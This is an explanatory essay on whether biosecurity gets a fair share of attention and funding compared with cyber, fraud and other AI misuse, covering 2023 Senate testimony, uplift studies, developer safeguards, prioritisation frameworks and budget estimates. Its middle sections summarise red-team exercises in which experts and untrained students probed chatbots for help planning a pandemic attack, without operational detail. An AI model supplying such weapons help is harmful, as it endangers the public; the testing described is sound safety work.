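# Has biosecurity received enough attention compared with other AI misuse risks?

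## The kinds of AI misuse and how biology came to lead the list

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. It ranges from a pupil making a fake nude picture of a classmate to a terrorist consulting a chatbot about a virus. Biological misuse has received particular attention since 2023. The head of a leading AI company singled it out before the US Senate, and in 2025 the largest developers switched on stronger safeguards against biological and related weapons before doing so for any other misuse. Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to the deliberate misuse of biology. People who study AI misuse disagree about whether biosecurity gets a fair share of the money, law and research devoted to the problem, partly because the terms are loose.

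### What counts as misuse

Misuse differs from other AI risks because a person intends the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that arise as AI spreads through society and the economy. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice has malfunctioned, but nobody intended harm. Misalignment is another problem, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers and users never wanted and works against them to achieve those goals. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a misused system may work exactly as its makers designed it.

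The categories leak a little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the theft of a model as a separate risk from misuse, though a thief may well steal a model in order to misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report* files some harms under malicious use that no one intends, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For comparing one misuse with another, though, the test of intent works well enough. Six kinds matter here:

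- Biological: someone with little laboratory training turns to a chatbot for help with a plan to spread a dangerous pathogen.
- Cyber: an intruder leaves 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in to an AI model, as one developer reported in November 2025.
- Fraud and impersonation: a scammer clones an executive's voice and talks an employee into transferring millions.
- Influence campaigns: the people behind a network of fake accounts have a model write their political posts.
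- Abusive imagery: a pupil runs a classmate's photograph through a "nudify" app and passes the result around the school.
- Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons: a terrorist group asks a model for help with a nerve agent such as sarin.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites real cases of intrusions, fraud, influence campaigns and abusive images, but relies on benchmark scores and controlled tests for biological and chemical weapons. Ranking these six kinds of misuse therefore means comparing harm that has already happened, even if it has been poorly counted, with harm that people fear.

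AI companies usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN, so a safeguard with that label covers more than biology. In practice, though, biology gets most of the attention. Developers have put less effort into testing for chemical risks, according to the same report.

### Biosecurity, biological tools and uplift

Biosafety is protection against laboratory accidents, such as a torn glove or a faulty air filter, while biosecurity is protection against people who mean harm, such as someone who steals a sample from a freezer or orders custom DNA for an attack. The two overlap because the same training and locks often serve both. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a critical review of the early research, that the usual laboratory rules address both accidental and malicious harm. Many writers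 also use "biosecurity" more broadly, for all protection against dangerous outbreaks.

Most outbreaks are natural. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) criticizes US policy for treating natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as one problem. Nabi argues that clinical sampling that tracks new variants of known diseases would miss an AI-designed sequence that resembles no known organism. But a vaccine factory is useful however the outbreak began. Some spending therefore addresses both problems, and any estimate of the effort on biosecurity depends on how much of this shared spending it includes.

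The AI systems of concern are general chatbots and biological AI tools. A general chatbot, built on a large language model, answers questions in plain language, and the worry is that it gives expert advice to people who could not otherwise get it. A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, mostly protein, DNA or RNA sequences. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The worry with these tools is that a skilled user could design something more harmful than what exists in nature. Researchers have already used one such model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. The gap between the two kinds of system is closing because chatbots that act as agents can now operate the specialised tools for users who could not do so themselves. Safeguards are much weaker for biological tools than for chatbots.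 The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

Most of the argument depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with internet access alone, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points, a 50% increase in successes. An experimenter who looked only at the chatbot group would overstate the chatbot's effect, because about 10 in 100 would have succeeded without it. Peppin and colleagues also use the term "marginal risk" for this comparison.

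Uplift is hard to measure directly because a realistic experiment on weapons could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers usually set harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Uplift on one task also doesn't show how likely an attack is, because someone who has the information must still complete a series of physical steps to cause mass casualties.

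### How biology came first

People feared biological weapons long before chatbots existed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development. The concern widened from states to terrorists after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use such weapons and the anthrax letters of 2001.

In the 2010s a fairly small circle of philanthropists and academics took up risks that could cripple or end civilisation, with pandemics and advanced AI both near the top of their list. Open Philanthropy, their largest funder at the time, ran grant programmes on both. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a standard text in that circle, ranked engineered pandemics second to AI among the threats it named. When language models began to answer technical questions well, many of the people who worried about AI already had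 biology in mind as an example of how it could be misused. That probably explains part of biology's head start, whether or not the head start was deserved.

Public attention turned to the biological misuse of AI in 2023. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, raised the risk with senators in March. On 25 July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made it the centre of a Senate hearing. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) divided AI's risks into those already present, those two to three years off and those further away, and asked senators to focus most on the middle group. Amodei explained that some steps towards a biological weapon need knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. The models of the day could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably", and he warned of a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would supply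 all of it in two to three years. Senators of both parties took up the warning, and Reuters reported it to a wider audience in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

The testimony drew on a red-team exercise, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a system before an attacker does. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the testimony, describes six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning a model through an interface without the usual monitoring. The model occasionally gave answers of expert quality, and the company judged its advantage over internet access "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Anthropic described biology as a test project for a method that it meant to apply to other fields. Biology led the list partly because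 Anthropic had tested it and had findings to report, whereas Amodei told the senators that the company "suspect[ed]" similar misuse in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains.

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes another demonstration, in which Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into the office building beside the White House in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The same year, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students with no scientific training test how far chatbots could help them plan an attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that the models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. But as Peppin and colleagues object, the exercise had no comparison group with internet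 access alone, so it could not measure uplift.

RAND and the AI company OpenAI then ran exercises with that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift from the models of the time. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, took part in both, and in Anthropic's tests of its Claude 3 model. So the same few specialists raised some of the alarm and did much of the testing. This overlap is less troubling because their tests did not simply confirm the alarm.

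Starting in September 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. All of these frameworks covered biological weapons. An American executive order of 2023 named biological threats as a subject for testing, and the new government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States began their own tests. Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, reviewed this activity in late 2024 and concluded that the published evidence did not support the popular concern. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones they considered, but their conclusion still holds as a judgement on the order of events, because the attention came before the careful measurement.

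In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger tier of protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Separate AI classifiers monitored users' inputs and the model's outputs, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic aimed these measures only at CBRN weapons. In June OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that coming models would probably reach the "High" level in its framework, at which a model could give meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training. On 17 July the company launched ChatGPT agent, its first product to carry that rating for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported.

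Both companies acted almost exactly two years after Amodei's 2023 forecast of two to three years, but neither had shown that its model crossed the threshold. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that its agent could help a novice to cause severe harm. They acted because they could not rule the danger out, which is a reasonable ground for caution but weaker support for the forecast than the timing suggests.

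In 2026 cyber misuse became as prominent a concern as biology. On 5 February OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) disclosed that the company was withholding its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Still, when reporters asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which added that the scenario was plausible but not likely.

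### Too little, too much, or the wrong things

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biosecurity gets too little attention compared with other kinds of AI misuse. Mythos pushed cyber to the top of the US policy agenda, and officials improvised their response. SecureBio expects them to do the same over biology, where the danger is harder to measure and the effects of a mistake can spread by themselves. SecureBio would presumably do some of the testing it recommends, which gives it a stake in the warning but does not make the warning wrong.

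Al Mauroni, who writes on weapons of mass destruction, takes the opposite view in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. An attacker still has to get the right strain and find a way to disperse it, and Mauroni doubts that a chatbot removes either obstacle. Mauroni argues that a disturbed loner would be more likely to buy a rifle, and that public money should go to natural pandemics, which are far more probable. The record gives this view some support, since Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. But almost all of that record comes from before attackers could consult AI, and the dispute is about whether AI changes it.

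Others object less to the amount of effort than to where it is directed. Hersman and Nelson argue that developers focus too narrowly on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that attention to AI alone may draw effort away from older gaps in biosecurity, such as vague rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. These objections are compatible with either of the other two views. For example, AI companies may devote too much of their testing to one kind of attacker while governments do too little to check who orders custom DNA.

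## What would count as enough attention

SecureBio and Mauroni could agree on every fact about biological attacks and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing them, because "enough" has at least four reasonable meanings. An imaginary country of 100 million people can show how they differ. AI-assisted fraud costs this country $10bn every year. The country also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted biological attack that would kill a million people and do $5 trillion of damage in all, about a year's national output. Faked nude pictures of schoolchildren cause almost no financial loss.

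### Four standards for "enough"

The simplest standard is that effort should be proportional to expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributes this rule to ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. If the expected harm were $5bn a year from a biological attack and $10bn from fraud, a country following the rule would spend twice as much on fraud as on biosecurity. Complaints about neglect often compare spending with harm in this way. *Strategic Cause Selection*, from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts roughly 100 times as much research funding.

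Under a proportional rule, funding doesn't depend on whether the money would work. Even if nobody knew how to prevent an attack, the country would still have to spend a third of the budget on biosecurity. In the standard itself, however, ISO (2018) tells organisations choosing a remedy to balance its benefits against its cost and effort. The rule also requires a separate estimate for each risk. Saeri and colleagues asked about weapons and cyberattacks as a single category, so their ratings can't be used to divide a budget between biology and cyber.

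A second standard is equal marginal value, which compares what the next dollar would do for each problem. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied it to global health, moving money whenever an extra dollar would do more good elsewhere. The paper compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with cancer in high-income countries, which killed about 7,420 people of that age. Seasonal malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year. A funder would start with malaria and fund the cheap opportunities until another dollar there saved no more children than a dollar spent on cancer. Both programmes might get money, but the malaria programme would probably be much larger.

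Suppose the invented country already spends $2bn on fraud and $1bn on biosecurity, in proportion to expected harm. The banks have taken the cheap precautions, so another $1m would prevent $2m of fraud. Another $1m for checks on DNA orders would lower the chance of an attack by a thousandth of its present level, which is worth $5m a year. The country should then move money to biosecurity under the marginal rule, even though its spending already satisfies the proportional one.

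In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra put the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) at about 20 to 30%, and that from biology at about 1 to 3%. If effort were proportional to risk, roughly ten times as many people would work on AI. Cotra nevertheless advised many generalists in AI safety to switch to biosecurity, partly because it was more neglected and partly because it offered more straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment. A proportional rule would not take into account how straightforward the work is. One reader replied that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology at all. Cotra was comparing biology with AI risk in general, mostly the risk of an AI takeover, so the advice does not rank biology against other misuse risks such as fraud or cyberattacks.

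Neither standard gives anybody a right to protection. A pupil whose classmates pass round a fake nude picture suffers a harm that adds little to a total in dollars and may be expensive for the police to pursue. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an "equity-based criterion", under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, whatever it costs. As a guide, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, it mostly weighs the cost of a precaution against the benefit.

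A minimum of this kind would require the invented country to deal properly with faked images of children before considering other uses for the money. It would do little for biosecurity. The attack would kill 1 person in 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, so each resident's yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of HSE's limit for the public. HSE has separate criteria for events that kill many people at once, and it accepts that society finds some consequences too extreme "however small the likelihood". It also reports the objection that this way of thinking leads regulators to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality and to spend too much on them.

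The fourth standard, insurance against the worst case, favours biosecurity most. A household pays more for fire cover than its average loss from fire, because losing the house would hurt far more than paying the premium. The invented country can absorb $10bn of fraud every year, but it could not easily absorb losing a year's output at once, so it might reasonably pay more than $5bn a year to remove the risk of the attack.

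*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows both the strength and the limit of this reasoning. In its simplest example, a catastrophe is certain to halve future consumption. If it is the only one, society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. If a second catastrophe of the same size is also coming, society would give up 40% to avert the first, because each remaining dollar matters more to people who expect to be poorer. But it would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%. If each costs 35% to avert, averting either one is worthwhile when the other is expected to happen, but society does best to avert exactly one.

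So a terrible worst case is not enough to justify the premium, because other potential catastrophes compete for the same money. Martin and Pindyck add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works when the projects are few and small relative to the whole economy. Most proposals on AI misuse are that small, so competition for money is a weaker objection to them than the 35% example suggests.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

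Of the four standards, equal marginal value is the hardest to apply, since nobody can see in advance what the next dollar will do. Funders therefore estimate it in parts. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by a group that advises people on careers with social impact, splits it into three factors:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

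The first factor is scale, or how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is solvability, also called tractability, which is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling their effort. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the effort might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from an easy problem, and perhaps 1% from one where progress is slow. The third factor, neglectedness, is larger when fewer resources already go to the problem. An extra $1m is a 100% increase for a field that has $1m, but a 0.1% increase for a field that has $1bn. When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done by an extra dollar.

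80,000 Hours credits the first version to Coefficient Giving, which calls scale "importance". Oehlsen describes the three criteria as only "additional proxies for estimating expected cost-effectiveness", for use where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. Neglect does not justify funding a problem that nobody can do anything about.

Oehlsen's own example is lead poisoning, which causes roughly 900,000 deaths a year by one estimate. Funders were spending only about $10m to $15m a year on it in poorer countries. There was also evidence that funding could help. After researchers traced lead in Bangladesh to a dye in turmeric, testing and fines cut the share of contaminated samples from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Few problems have such clear evidence. Because tractability is hard to judge a few years ahead, Coefficient Giving now gives it somewhat less weight and gives importance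 more. That change would tend to favor any problem with a very bad worst case.

80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident when one problem leads another by four points or more, a factor of 100, and treats a lead of three or less as closer to a toss-up. It also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one, as malaria does against "global health", and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Scale and neglectedness must therefore refer to the same problem. An advocate of biosecurity who counted the deaths from every possible pandemic, but only the budgets aimed at deliberate attacks, would badly overstate the case.

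### What the next dollar is worth

A little mathematics shows how much depends on the count. Suppose that spending F on a problem produces a benefit of k · ln(F), where k is a constant for that problem. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly. Each doubling of F adds the same amount, about 0.69k, whether the budget goes from $1m to $2m or from $1bn to $2bn. The value of the next unit of spending is the slope of this curve:

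Marginal value = k/F

Here k combines scale and solvability, and 1/F is neglectedness.

Owen Cotton-Barratt defends the logarithm as a good first approximation for fields with many different problems, where people tend to take the best opportunities first. One piece of evidence is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially, as a logarithm predicts.

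If k/F is higher for one problem than for another, a funder can do more good by moving a dollar to the problem with the higher value. Moving money stops helping when k/F is equal for both, which happens when the ratio of the two budgets equals the ratio of the two values of k. If the problems are equally solvable, k depends only on scale, so in this model it is best to fund them in proportion to their scale unless one is easier to solve than the other.

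In an invented example, problem A has k = 30 and receives $0.3bn a year, while problem B has k = 10 and receives $10bn. The first extra dollars yield benefit at a rate of 30/0.3 = 100 units per billion on A and 10/10 = 1 on B. A's rate falls quickly as spending grows, so a full extra billion would yield about 44 units on A, compared with 0.95 on B. The best division of the combined $10.3bn is three to one, with about $7.7bn for A and $2.6bn for B, which would cut B's budget by roughly three-quarters.

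Suppose that A is the prevention of deliberate pandemics. Someone might reasonably count vaccine research, hospital preparedness and disease surveillance as spending on A, bringing its total to $25bn. The marginal value of A would then fall to 30/25 = 1.2, compared with 1 for B. A's best share of the larger combined total would be $26.25bn, only $1.25bn more than it already has. Neither the danger nor the actual spending would have changed, but A's lead on the 80,000 Hours scale would shrink from four points, just enough for reasonable confidence, to less than a fifth of a point.

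The answer therefore depends on what a person counts, and both of these counts are extreme. With k unchanged, the narrow count implies that $24.7bn of vaccine research and surveillance does nothing against an attack, while the broad count implies that each of those dollars helps as much as a dollar aimed at attacks. If each helps 5% as much, A has the equivalent of about $1.5bn and leads by roughly 20 to 1. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, and accounts for indirect effort by scoring a problem as less solvable where much of the useful work happens indirectly. This method is sound if people remember to adjust the solvability score.

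The shape of the curve matters too. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a gentler curve for GiveWell, a group that recommends charities. On the logarithmic curve, ten times the spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth. On the gentler one it cuts that value only to about two-fifths. With the same values of k, A's lead over B comes out as follows:

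| What goes into A's total | A's spending | Lead on the logarithmic curve | Lead on the gentler curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work aimed at A | $0.3bn | 100 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| That work, plus related work at 5 cents in the dollar | $1.5bn | 20 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| All related work in full | $25bn | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

A stays ahead in every row, but a lead of 2 to 1 is well within the error of any real estimate of k.

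### Where the model fails

A smooth curve poorly describes the returns to defences that work only when complete. If half the companies that sell custom DNA check their customers, an attacker can go to the other half, so money spent getting the last few companies to check may achieve more than money spent on the first few. A commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* pointed out that the same is true of campaigns for new laws, because a bill that falls one vote short changes nothing. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) allows for such cases, saying that true returns often rise over some stretches even though returns generally diminish in expectation. Cotton-Barratt also says that the logarithm fits badly at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower.

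A small budget can also be a sign that other funders have good reason not to give more. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers the extreme case in which every funder is well informed and shares the same values. They would already have moved their money to wherever it did most good, so a problem would go unfunded only if it didn't merit funding. Real funders are far less informed about AI misuse, where much of the evidence is a year or two old. Still, anyone who calls biosecurity neglected ought to be able to give a reason why other funders have passed it over, such as a preference for addressing harms they can already see.

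The model treats A and B as separate, but many defences serve both. An AI company that verifies its users and protects its models from theft hinders both hackers and would-be poisoners. Martin and Pindyck similarly point out that measures against nuclear terrorism might also help to avert a biological attack. Counting the whole cost of a shared defence towards one problem overstates the funding for that problem and understates the funding for the other.

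Some of the money can't be moved from one risk to another. A bank pays for fraud checks because fraud costs it money, and if it cut those checks, it would not send the savings to a biosecurity laboratory. No single person controls the combined budget, so nobody could act on a calculated result such as "B should lose three-quarters of its money." A foundation, a ministry or an AI company's safety team can more usefully ask where its own next dollar should go.

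### Attention other than money

Laws, research, staff and publicity are also kinds of attention, and they are hard to convert into dollars. 80,000 Hours scores money, full-time staff and active supporters separately, giving the same score to $100m a year, 1,000 staff or a million supporters. It then uses whichever of the three shows the most resources, which can hide a shortage in the others. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more*, which draws on conversations with people in biosecurity, reports that the field has a clear plan and available funding but too few people who can lead a large project. If that is right, more funding would achieve little until the field had more of these people.

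A law can do a great deal on a small budget. If a government requires DNA makers to check their customers, the companies bear most of the cost, so the change would hardly show in a table of public spending. Research can also show whether a risk deserves the other kinds of attention. Publicity is the least reliable of the five. It can bring in money and laws, but it can also go beyond what the evidence supports, as it did in 2023, and a well-known problem can still have too few people working on it.

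### The argument for putting biosecurity first

The case for giving biosecurity priority over other work on AI misuse rests on four premises:

1. People are doing less about biological misuse than about other kinds of AI misuse.
2. AI raises the danger of a biological attack.
3. The worst biological case is worse than the worst case of other misuse.
4. Extra effort would help more in biosecurity than elsewhere.

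In the model's terms, the first premise is that F is small. The second and third concern the probability of an attack and the damage it would do, and together they imply that the scale of the problem is large. If "helps more" in the fourth premise means more good per dollar overall, the premise restates the conclusion. It adds something only if it is a claim about tractability, that a given effort would remove a larger share of the biological risk than of the other risks.

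The second premise also has to be comparative. If AI helps a biological attacker somewhat and a hacker a great deal, it raises both dangers but gives more reason to worry about hacking. If AI added nothing to the biological danger, biosecurity might still deserve more money for other reasons, such as natural pandemics, but there would be no special reason to fund it from a budget for AI misuse.

People sometimes infer the conclusion too quickly from the third premise. The editorial *From cyber-security to biosecurity* (2026) calls biosecurity risks "far worse than cyber-security ones" because AI might conceivably give a lone misanthrope the power to end humanity. That reason is about how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is or whether more spending would prevent it.

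Somebody who cares most about insurance will rely on the third premise and may accept a fairly low probability, though spending that gives no protection is wasted on any view. Somebody who cares about marginal value needs only the product of the factors to be higher than for other uses of the money, so a very bad worst case can make up for a fairly generous existing budget, but nothing can make up for zero tractability. Evidence that biosecurity already gets plenty of money would therefore only weaken the argument, whereas the argument would fail if a critic showed that further spending would not lower the chance or the toll of an attack.

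## How much money goes to each risk

Budgets are a poor guide to whether people are doing less about biological misuse than about other kinds of AI misuse, because hardly anybody has a budget specifically for AI misuse. Governments pay for vaccines and software fixes that would help against any outbreak or intruder, whether or not AI was involved, while AI companies contribute mostly by giving away their own products. Depending on the figures chosen, someone could argue that biosecurity gets less than a hundredth as much money as cyber defence, or fifty times as much.

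### Biosecurity in the broadest sense

The broadest estimate puts the world's spending on biosecurity at about $130bn a year, roughly 1.3% of all health spending. It comes from a rough tally that a researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy made by early 2024, in no more than 40 hours. The tally defines biosecurity broadly to include vaccine development, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens make people ill. Governments account for up to $100bn of the total and charitable foundations for about $1bn.

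The part on foundations is more reliable, because the researcher spent about 34 of the 40 hours on it. The researcher searched the web on about twenty topics, from influenza to germ-killing ultraviolet light, and found more than 100 foundations. For each one, the researcher looked for annual reports and grant records, then guessed a low and a high figure for its yearly spending on biosecurity. The guesses added up to between $780m and $1.6bn. The Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the vaccine coalition CEPI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation supplied about four-fifths of the midpoint. As a check, the researcher took 1% of all charitable giving to health and got $1.3bn.

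The $130bn estimate is based on about three hours' work. Judging from British and American figures, the researcher assumed that governments give about 1% of their health spending to biosecurity, then scaled the result up to include private money. Governments spend $7.7tn on health, and 1% of that would be $77bn, so the researcher's $100bn estimate for government spending is generous. The first version mistook a White House request for $88.2bn over five years for a single year's budget. After a reader pointed this out, the researcher replaced it with a 2023 estimate of $24.3bn from the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research group, and conceded that the true total for governments might be half of the $100bn. The researcher was about 70% confident of being right within a factor of two or three under this definition of biosecurity, and widened that to a factor of five to allow for doubt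 about the definition.

American officials have counted more narrowly. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) put the President's request for the same year at about $11bn across 16 departments and agencies, excluding emergency money for Covid-19. Requests can differ from final spending, but the $13bn gap probably comes mostly from which programmes were counted.

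A narrower count covers medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs and tests for use in an emergency. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department, gives $6.7bn for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. That sum includes treatments for chemical, radiological and nuclear injuries, but not the Pentagon's own programmes.

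ASPR also estimates that the country needs $66.9bn for countermeasures over five years, and that funding at the level proposed for 2026 would fall $33.5bn short. This shortfall is weak evidence of neglect, because ASPR worked out the need "without regard to competing priorities", and an agency will always see uses for more money than it has. About 83% of the shortfall belongs to BARDA, the office that pays companies to develop countermeasures. BARDA's officials would like $13.7bn in 2027, compared with a request of under $1.8bn for 2026. Pandemic influenza is the most expensive threat in the estimate, followed by drug-resistant infection, so most of the missing money would go towards dangers that arise without an attacker, although a better flu vaccine or a faster way of making one might also help against an attack.

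Two older studies tried to separate spending on deliberate attacks from other spending. Sell and Watson (2013) examined the proposed American civilian biodefence budget for fiscal 2014, which totalled $6.69bn. Only $835m, or 12%, was for programmes solely for biodefence. The other 88% was for programmes that also served public health, science or international security. *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, relays a finding that only 2% of more than $36bn went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. The rest went to coping with an attack or to research.

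Neither share is recent, but if both still held, the $11bn would include about $1.3bn for purely biodefence work and $220m for keeping people from acquiring weapons. One government's annual biosecurity spending could therefore be anywhere from $220m to $24.3bn, a 110-fold range, depending on what counts as biosecurity.

### Money for the worst outbreaks and for AI

Foundations that worry chiefly about catastrophic outbreaks give much less than the large health charities. The 2024 tally assigned them $38m, about 4% of the foundations' $1bn. The researcher counted the budgets of four funders with that focus, of which Open Philanthropy's $30m was by far the largest, and nothing from anybody else. This method is blunt because it classifies money by the funder's main concern rather than by what the money would do. Wellcome's support for fast vaccine development would count for zero, though fast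 vaccines are among the things people would most want in a catastrophe.

The tally is also out of date, because Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has greatly increased its giving. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 11 May 2026, mentions "hundreds of millions" in biosecurity grants to date and an expected total of more than $100m for 2026. If every other foundation's giving had stayed the same since the tally, the share going to catastrophic risk would have risen from 4% to about 10%.

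Only part of that $100m is for AI misuse. Coefficient Giving invited proposals on protective masks and clean air, which would help in any outbreak, as well as on safeguards for risky technology, policy, and bringing new people into the field. For work on AI and biology, it mainly wanted tests of AI models credible enough that a bad result would make somebody act, and safeguards that would still work as AI gets better at writing code.

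Grants purely for the biological misuse of AI can be very small. The Hewlett Foundation gave a University of Virginia team $3.4m in September 2026 to find out whether a model's test scores predict what people can do with it in a laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. OpenAI funded a project on sharing information about AI biothreats across borders, run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. In *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, Scientific American could not establish the amount, but it must have been under $1m because OpenAI had committed $1m in total to 14 organisations, an average of about $71,000 each.

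### Cash and credits

Each of those 14 organisations could also claim up to $1m in credits for OpenAI's models, so on paper OpenAI's offer was worth up to $15m, of which $1m was cash. Most of what AI developers have publicly pledged to biosecurity is in kind, meaning model credits, access or staff time instead of cash. The largest such commitment is British.

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with a headline value of up to £300m. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is to provide £100m, OpenAI £100m in computing and model credits plus access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100m in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company with its own biological AI models, are also to help, but no sum is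 attached to their contributions. The companies' share is not cash, as Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government did not announce a director, a site, a start date or the number of years over which it would spend its £100m, which would fund a large laboratory over two years but a modest one over ten.

The lab's name is slightly misleading, because AI is mainly the lab's tool. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, which would be worth doing even if no terrorist used AI. But the government gives AI-enabled threats as one of its reasons for the lab, so an estimate of spending against AI misuse should include part of the £100m, though it is hard to say how much.

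A credit's face value is normally the price a customer would have paid. Providing it may cost the company less, and costs little if nobody spends it, which is one reason the words "up to" matter. For the recipient, a credit is worth its face value only if they would otherwise have bought that much of the product. A laboratory can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. If biosecurity mainly lacks people who can run large projects, as some people in the field believe, £200m of credits will relieve that shortage less than a fraction of that sum spent on salaries would.

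Other support has no price, so it can't be added to a funding total. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, offers a specialised biology model to vetted developers and to partners in the US government. The model may be valuable to someone designing a vaccine.

### Cyber defence

On 3 September 2026, seven weeks before the British announcement, OpenAI committed $1bn to cyber defence. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, this covers subsidised access to its cyber models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. Most of it is therefore in kind too, and "subsidised" suggests that some recipients will pay part of the price. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), American water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments,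 community banks and non-profits come first, with other countries to follow.

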